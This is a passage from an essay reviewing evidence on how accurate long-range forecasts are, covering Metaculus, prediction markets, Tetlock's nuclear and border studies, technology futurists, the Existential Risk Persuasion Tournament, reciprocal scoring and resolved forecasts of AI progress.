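Dillon also scored the Metaculus community prediction on 798 yes-or-no questions. He grouped forecasts by how long before resolution they were made, so a question open for three years had its early forecasts in a long-horizon group and its late ones in a short-horizon group. Many of the same questions therefore appear in each group. The average score was 0.151 within a year of resolution and 0.167 and 0.169 in the two longer-horizon groups, so accuracy was lower at longer horizons, as expected, but only slightly. The crowd was very well calibrated within a year of resolution, but further out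 it too overestimated how often events would happen.

niplav had earlier examined about 48,000 community forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, at horizons of a day to ten years. Between questions, the correlation between a question's length and its Brier score was −0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on PredictionBook, which is almost no relationship. Within questions, forecasts on both sites generally became more accurate as resolution approached.

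niplav then tried to estimate how far ahead people can forecast before they do no better than chance. This meant fitting a curve to the decline within each Metaculus question and extending it. One type of curve gave an average limit of 4.4 years. Another gave 5 × 10²⁰ years, which is far longer than the age of the universe. Both curves describe the same data, so the limit depends almost entirely on which one the analyst prefers.

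Few long-range questions have resolved, which is the main obstacle to measuring how accuracy changes with the horizon. In March 2023 Vasco Grilo collected 5,335 Metaculus questions, which averaged about 28 years from publication to actual or expected resolution. Only 2,337 had resolved. Among 1,374 questions that he could give a Brier score, accuracy had almost no correlation (0.01) with the time from publication to resolution. Only eight questions had a forecast from five years before resolution that he could score.

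Eight questions are enough to detect only very large errors. The count must have grown since 2023, because questions that opened in 2021 can now qualify. But Metaculus began only in 2015, so it has very few forecasts old enough to score at ten years.

### Markets and tournaments up to a year ahead

Kalshi and Polymarket have far more resolved questions, but over much shorter horizons. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, started with about 194,000 markets. He removed sports, cryptocurrency prices and other subjects he considered useless for decisions, which left 6,797 markets, of which 5,703 had settled. He scored prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with heavier trading tended to be more accurate, but he found no significant relationship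 in shorter ones.

A reader noticed that prices 90 days ahead seemed about as accurate as prices 30 days ahead, and asked whether traders had learned nothing from two months of news. The author replied that the two groups contained different markets. He had compared forecasts on the same questions at both horizons on other platforms, and the 30-day forecasts were more accurate.

Le found that Kalshi prices are more compressed towards 50% a month or more before closing, but this is also partly a comparison of different contracts, since contracts open for less than a month have no prices that early. The cost of tying up money also affects prices. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) tries to correct for this by dividing each price by a discount factor for its horizon.

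The best evidence on year-ahead forecasts by people selected for their accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports. The chart shows discrimination, or how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't. The usual measure is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher figure to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Giving every event a 5% chance also scores 0.5, so forecasters can't raise their score by calling everything unlikely.

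About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer horizons, though he says we can't know.

That flat stretch is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months. The results at 375 days must therefore come from the minority of questions that stayed open for more than a year. If those questions were easier, accuracy could have fallen at longer horizons without the results showing it.

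### Nuclear weapons and borders, up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had asked some questions with much longer horizons before the Good Judgment Project. A few of them ran for 25 years, and the last of those came due in 2022. People often cite his earlier research as showing that experts' accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy had declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he heard the claim.

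*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The paper counted people as specialists if the subject had been a substantial part of their work. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists in 1997.

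The same people judged the same countries over all three periods, so the longer forecasts could not look better because their subjects were easier. But the share of events that happened changed between periods, so the table includes two simple rules for comparison. The first is to always answer "no", and the second is to always give the period's actual base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

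| Question and horizon | Events that happened | Always "no" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
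| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Brier scores got worse for everybody as the horizon lengthened, including the simple rules, so comparing people's scores with the base rate's is more informative. On questions about borders, people scored about a third better than the base rate at five and ten years but only an eighth better at 25, and specialists had no advantage. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still half that of the base-rate rule at 25 years.

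*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentaries on the study, added scores for discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events from non-events. On nuclear questions, specialists' scores fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, which is still well above chance. The length of the horizon clearly mattered, but the subject mattered at least as much, since the 25-year nuclear forecasts scored higher than the five-year border forecasts.

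The specialists' average 25-year probabilities were 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, all of which went on to test nuclear weapons. Non-specialists gave each of them between 51% and 54%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than non-specialists for most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear, including 1% for Taiwan and 5% for South Korea. Their largest miss was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance. Recoding Iran as a nuclear power did not remove the specialists' advantage, though it suggests that the result depends heavily on a few countries.

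The study's main weakness is that it has few independent cases. The five nuclear "yes" outcomes at 25 years came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both 1988 and 1997. The paper reports a highly significant advantage for specialists (p < 0.001), based on 126 comparisons. But a country supplies three of those comparisons, one for each period, every time it is listed, and most countries supply six, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

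Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and they describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history". They also acknowledge that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. In *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, Poast credits the study with assessing forecasts systematically instead of cherry-picking successes and failures, but calls the forecasts medium-term.

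Even if the experts' advantage is real, it may not extend to other subjects. Another commentator, Treisman, argued that experts do best where causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. To build nuclear weapons, a country needs particular technology and a motive, and specialists can look for both, whereas borders change for many more reasons.

The study also reveals an error that people make when they lengthen a forecast. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

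1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this, although nuclear specialists came closest. A forecaster may, however, have good reasons to expect the danger to fade.

Over 25 years, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by six percentage points on average and underestimated border changes by three. Their errors therefore went in both directions, unlike those on PredictionBook, where people expected too much change. Lowering every long-range probability of change to correct for the PredictionBook pattern would have made the border forecasts worse.

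### Retrospective studies of technology forecasts

Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities for clearly defined events. Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most old technology forecasts neither gave probabilities nor clearly defined the events they predicted. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from these forecasts.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a computer that beats people at chess would count. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1967 gave a figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. A later study found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed, and one counted people from age 15.

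Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who was 50% confident in each, but a terrible one for someone who was 90% confident. There is usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, and no sign that anyone had planned to check them, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found a few studies that scored large collections of long-range forecasts, but he thought they all had many of these problems.

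Studies of long-range technology forecasts have found very different accuracy rates. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found an average accuracy of 76% for forecasts made two or three decades ahead. It also cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% at shorter horizons.

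Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues used forecasts that named a year, and counted one as successful if the event missed that year by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as fully correct if the technology was ready by 2020, however early it had arrived. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armed drones would hunt in swarms by 2020, and the technology was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as fully correct, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the event didn't fall between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

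A forecast made five years ahead has to be right to within a year and a half, and one made 20 years ahead to within six years. Since longer forecasts are given more leeway, the drop from 38% to 14% is some evidence that people get worse at dating technologies further ahead. But the short and long forecasts were about different events, and Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the random forecasts that Fye and colleagues used for comparison.

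He commissioned a follow-up from the same research group, limited to long-range forecasts. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd rulings. He advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of which was a military adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, and could give partial credit. A technology counted if a working system had passed its tests, even if no army had adopted it. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a score, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

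The 76% is hard to interpret without a baseline. A military analyst in 1996 could have predicted many improvements to equipment that armies were already developing. Kott and Perconti also removed the original authors' caveats, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020". The list includes opposing forecasts for some technologies. One source predicted that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun, and another predicted that such guns would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles. The study does not count important technologies that all five sources missed, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps its most profound limitation.

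Their comparison between kinds of technology is more useful, because the same scientists judged both kinds by the same rules. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 87%, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 65%. Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar pattern, with about 80% correct in computing and communications and less than half in other fields. Albright thought this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

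Kott and Perconti cite two other studies with encouraging results but weak tests. In 1981 researchers made 18 predictions about mental health care, nine that something would happen and nine that it would not, and 13 were right thirty years later. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, reported that its dates for technologies ten years away were typically no more than three years off. Those dates were for when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when that had happened.

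### Science-fiction writers and other futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach by asking the research firm Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. One of the two Arb researchers he worked with was Misha Yagudin of Samotsvety. Karnofsky explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted people who had thought seriously about developments somewhat like advanced AI, and who were not famous simply because their predictions had come true.

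Over about eight weeks, Arb searched all the non-fiction by the three writers that it could get in digital form, found hundreds of predictions, and worked with contractors to score them. It published the results and offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed in response to a correction. Karnofsky's conclusion was modest. On his blog Cold Takes, he described other research on futurists as broadly consistent with his view but mostly ambiguous.

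The programmer and blogger Dan Luu reviewed past predictions in detail in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* and argued, against both Karnofsky and Arb, that futurists have done quite badly overall. He also took the futurists' record as evidence against current attempts to choose charitable projects by predicting the world decades ahead. Karnofsky had an interest in the opposite conclusion, because his foundation made grants based on such predictions.

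A count of hits and misses can't settle this argument because it ignores how likely each prediction looked at the time. Being right about five out of ten is very good for a writer who named unlikely inventions, but bad for one who predicted that existing trends would continue. A scorer working decades later has to guess how likely each prediction looked, already knowing which inventions arrived.

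## Whether short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts

Samotsvety and the superforecasters have excellent short-run records but almost no resolved long-range forecasts, while most of the people whose long-range forecasts have resolved had no tested record on short questions. Trusting the superforecasters and Samotsvety about 2060 therefore means assuming that whatever made them accurate over months still works over decades. The most direct test of that assumption is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, but so far only its first three years of questions have resolved.

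### Reasons to expect carry-over and reasons to doubt it

Good forecasters start from base rates, are well calibrated, and change their minds when new evidence arrives, whatever the subject. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that superforecasters in IARPA's tournaments were well calibrated on elections, pandemics and economic output, and also on simulations of complex social systems. Forecasters can't follow the news about a simulation, so this is some evidence of a general skill.

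Starting from past frequencies clearly helps with some distant questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander puts the historical rate of very deadly natural pandemics at about 25% a century, or 20% for the years to 2100. XPT superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at 4% and subject experts at 8%, and Alexander considers both forecasts reasonable because medicine has improved. The two groups also gave similar forecasts of global warming. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where there were few or no past cases to count.

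Good forecasters are also sceptical of exciting stories. This should help at long horizons, where PredictionBook users expected too much change, but it makes forecasts worse when a technology changes course. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, recalled that many of the others saw recent AI progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He thought this was understandable for people who followed AI through headlines, since the field had been overstating its progress for 75 years. The base rate of disappointment was real, but it turned out to be a poor guide to the next three years.

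Updating helps less over long horizons. On a three-month question, every revision counts toward a forecaster's score. Someone who needs a probability for 2060 today can't use the revisions that forecasters will make in the 2040s. Forecasters also don't always revise after large developments. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

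*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that superforecasters earned their title on tightly defined questions with clear outcomes, so their accuracy depends on being asked that kind of question. They also got regular feedback. A forecaster on Good Judgment Open can learn within months that their 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time. Nobody has had such feedback on a long series of thirty-year forecasts.

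The probabilities are different too, since many of the XPT's answers were far below 1%, well outside the range that IARPA preferred. Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead researcher, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader points out that when the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less.

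Groups with excellent short-run records have given very different answers to similar long-range questions, so a good short-run record does not seem to narrow down the answer very much. If short-run skill carried over reliably, their answers should be similar. In summer 2022, according to Alexander, Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the XPT's superforecasters gave 9%. Samotsvety put the chance of a hostile AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, while the superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at about 2%. The definitions differ, particularly in the second comparison, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large.

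### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering a single question. The tournament had 59 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. The institute later gave a total of 172 questions, presumably counting each date within a question separately.

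*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined separate groups of superforecasters or experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated and forecast again. In the last stage, participants could read arguments from other teams before giving their final answers. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

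The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead to shared estimates, but few people changed their minds. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help to decide whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%, which makes it only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure.

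Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence confirming their own views when they face less risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong. They found that participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. Forecasters may be careful partly because they expect to be scored, which is a direct reason to doubt that short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts.

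The debates were also less thorough than the design suggests. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

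The experts who stayed were not typical of their fields. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the gap between the groups partly reflects who volunteered.

More time would probably not have closed the gap. In a follow-up study, Karger's team brought together 22 people, half of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at around 25% and half at 0.1%. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In Karger's view they came to understand each other's arguments, but the two sides barely moved closer together. The team also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides together. The best one would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

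### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

For questions beyond 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose, the organiser divides good forecasters into two teams, and each forecaster's reward depends on the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median. In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters.

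Suppose the five members of one team give an event by 2100 probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 3%. On the other team, one forecaster submits 4% and another submits 20%:

| Forecast | Squared distance from the other team's median | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0001 | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.0289 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The first forecaster wins the prize now, whatever happens by 2100. If the second forecaster had good reasons for 20% that the other team had missed, the rule would penalise them for using those reasons.

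The argument for the method is that the truth is the easiest answer for separate teams to agree on, but they could also agree on other answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize if their answers all match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once two of them have settled on one of these answers, the third gains nothing by choosing another. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the modelling, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the best choice is to do the modelling too.

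They also discuss private information, laziness and collusion. Large teams reduce the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anonymous teams make collusion harder, and requiring written contributions makes it harder to be lazy.

Shared error is a much more serious problem for long-range questions. In their mathematical model, each forecaster sees the truth plus an independent error, so the errors tend to cancel. Suppose everyone also shares an error b, perhaps because they all treat AI progress as hype. If the truth is θ and a forecaster's own error is e, they submit θ + b + e, and the average of a large group is θ + b. The distance that determines the reward is

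(θ + b + e) − (θ + b) = e,

while the forecaster's real error is b + e. The shared error has disappeared from the score. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. On a question about 2100, that reply assumes the very carry-over that needs testing.

Reciprocal scoring did well in a short-run experiment in June 2021, in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly told participants that prizes would depend on accuracy (ordinary scoring), on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or on a lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, reciprocal and ordinary scoring produced almost the same accuracy (−0.52 and −0.53), and both beat the lottery group (−0.34). Reciprocal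 scoring was slightly worse on a second measure that used people's whole range of estimates. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it can't show that their shared beliefs about 2100 are right, because its questions resolved in less than four weeks.

In the XPT, people who predicted others' views well, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar thinks these forecasts may deserve extra weight if reciprocal scores turn out to track accuracy.

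But the superforecasters' advantage in these scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know each other's views because they are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which leads to smaller errors when their own views are common. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, but misjudging the other participants doesn't necessarily make them worse judges of AI.

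### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons, with horizons of up to about three years. These results therefore test whether superforecasters' skill extends to somewhat longer horizons and more technical subjects than those in their earlier tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Effort may explain some of the public's lower accuracy,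 since superforecasters in the 2021 experiment typically spent 135 minutes on a survey that took other people about 40.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Combining forecasts helped a great deal, as it had in Alexander's contests. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat extending the trend.

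The overall tie conceals a large difference on AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
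| Mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so the table is closer to one or two observations than to four. If the questions had been independent, the results would have been strong evidence for the experts' view of AI, because the experts' four probabilities multiplied together come to about 65 times the superforecasters'.

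The forecasts of climate technology were wrong in the other direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. These results therefore fit a simpler explanation than superior knowledge of AI, which is that specialists may tend to be optimistic about how fast technology will advance and happened to be right about AI. An adjustment that corrected the superforecasters' AI forecasts would have made their climate forecasts worse.

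### What the missing correlation can show

The institute also checked whether participants who did better on the 38 questions held different views about long-run risk. If the more accurate participants were consistently less worried, for example, that would be a reason to worry less. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result undermines a common argument for low estimates of AI risk, that superforecasters give low estimates and are more accurate than experts. In this tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on short-run questions, and the most accurate participants were not noticeably less worried about AI. The result equally undermines the argument that people who predicted AI progress must be right about its dangers, at least when their accuracy on other subjects is also counted.

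It is much weaker evidence that skill doesn't carry over. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If these questions were as informative as the Good Judgment Project's, the same formula as before would give a reliability of about 0.41, and the expected correlation would be the true one multiplied by √0.41, or 0.64. A true correlation of 0.2 would then appear as about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. If the questions overlapped so much that they gave only as much information as ten independent ones, even a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.12.

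Also, nearly all the participants were probably better forecasters than the average person, and a relationship that is obvious across the whole population can be hard to see among people of similar ability.

Skill could even carry over perfectly without producing any correlation between forecasters' skill and their estimates. Suppose the right estimate of some risk were 5%, skilled forecasters all said about 5%, and unskilled ones were equally likely to guess far too low or far too high. Both groups would have about the same median, but the skilled group's estimates would vary much less. Looking for this pattern would require comparing the spread of estimates within each group, not just the medians.

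A proper test of carry-over would compare the same people's accuracy at short and long horizons. The institute plans to do this with the XPT, which it designed to compare accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 2030 questions will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. They cover carbon capture, global temperature, nuclear weapon use and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will, and experts gave 9%.

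### Lifland's ranking of AI forecasters

People who want an estimate of AI risk now have to decide whom to trust without that test. Eli Lifland gave his own answer in September 2022, when he published Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts. He ranked sources by how much weight he would give them if he were deferring to others:

1. Individuals with great judgement who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known model of AI timelines
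2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters
4. AI experts with great judgement who haven't spent much time on AI risk
5. Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI experts

Lifland ranked forecasters mainly by how much time they had spent thinking about the specific question. Short-run records were secondary, since he put two people without tournament records at the top. He gave little weight to surveys of AI experts because he thought most of them had incoherent views on very powerful AI and didn't see forecasting it as their job. He was least sure about the fourth group, which he thought could rank anywhere from second to fourth.

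One early result favours Cotra over the superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that by 2023 the price of computing power had already moved outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence range. Cotra's forecast was also wrong, but it was certain to end up closer. This result covers only one quantity, an input to a model she had spent a long time building.

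Lifland ranked Samotsvety above the superforecasters based mostly on personal experience, and said he was biased. About five of its members had some AI expertise. Lifland's came from some undergraduate research and a job at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to reasoning. The XPT results support his doubts about superforecasters, who did badly on AI benchmarks. But Samotsvety might not have done better, since Lifland had made similar errors himself.

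It is also unclear how much reading Carlsmith's report helped the group. Most of the eleven Samotsvety members who gave a probability of AI takeover by 2100 had read it, yet their estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Participants in Karger's follow-up study also spent many hours on the subject and still disagreed. Reading may still improve accuracy, but it evidently doesn't lead intelligent people to the same answer.

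A reply to a reader's question below the XPT summary gives three reasons to prefer the superforecasters: there were more of them, they had incentives, and those with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest risk estimates. The first is the most convincing, since a median of 88 forecasts depends much less on a few individuals than a combination of eleven does. But a larger group doesn't remove an error that most of its members share, and reciprocal scoring doesn't penalise it. The reply also includes a guess that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

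The XPT supports ranking the AI experts above the superforecasters, which Lifland's own uncertainty allows. The experts' average probability for the four AI outcomes was two and a half times as high as the superforecasters'. However, these experts had volunteered for months of forecasting, so their results don't vindicate the surveys that Lifland ranked last.

Lifland's low opinion of Metaculus is less well supported on general questions. In Alexander's 2023 contest, Metaculus scored higher than Samotsvety's entry, even though many of its forecasters had presumably put little work into each question. Combining many shallow forecasts can work well when the relevant facts are in the news, but it may work less well for AI risk, where Lifland complained that few forecasters had studied the arguments at all.

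After that contest, a commenter on the XPT announcement noted that Samotsvety, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford had all done well and all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. This is the opposite of the pattern in the XPT's reciprocal scores. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that the three were socially connected, so their similar views on AI may come from their shared community.

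## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

The XPT's resolved AI questions are a small sample, but well over a hundred other forecasts of AI progress have come due. The older ones are mostly from Metaculus and the newest are from LEAP. Most forecasts of AI capabilities predicted slower progress than occurred, though the size of the error varied widely from year to year. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate.

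### Metaculus and Hypermind up to 2023

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts. The 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023. The Metaculus Prediction, the site's old skill-weighted aggregate, had an average log score of 0.701 when these questions closed. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0, and about 70% of the forecasts beat that. The average for all resolved questions about dates and quantities on the site was 2.17.

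Metaculus may be better at forecasting AI than these results suggest. Many of the questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site, so forecasters couldn't update on news from that period.

The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors on different subjects cancelled out. AI systems improved faster than the crowd expected on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected. Some of the measures of computing power and research output are weak indicators of AI progress, however, because the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends partly on conference deadlines.

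Forecasts on questions that resolved about two years after closing scored about as well as forecasts on those that resolved within one year. Two years is too short to infer much about the accuracy of forecasts for the 2040s.

Metaculus published a broader analysis in 2023, after a critic had called its AI forecasts close to chance. The critic relied on a subset of the yes-or-no questions, where the Brier score was 0.237, close to the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. On all 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207. A simulation by Metaculus suggested that a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities would score worse than that nearly a quarter of the time. The mediocre score may therefore be due more to hard questions than to poor judgement.

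The crowd did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and used the continuous ranked probability score,

∫₀¹ (F(x) − I(x))² dx,

where F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to an answer of x or less, and I(x) is 1 if the true answer is x or less and 0 if it isn't. This is the average Brier score over every possible question of the form "Will the answer be x or less?" Someone who puts all their probability on one value scores exactly the distance by which it misses. The community prediction averaged 0.096, as good as naming a single figure each time and missing by about a tenth of the range. An even spread would have scored 0.172.

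Metaculus counted questions about export bans, AI laws and company funding in this total. It warns that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular question, such as the date of AGI.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged contests on Hypermind that focused on benchmark scores, where Metaculus had underestimated the pace of progress. Lifland's two big misses on Hypermind were also about benchmark scores. The journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author concluded that the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people.

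Six years before ChatGPT appeared, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their estimates with what happened and judged them "just right" overall.

### A survey about 2025

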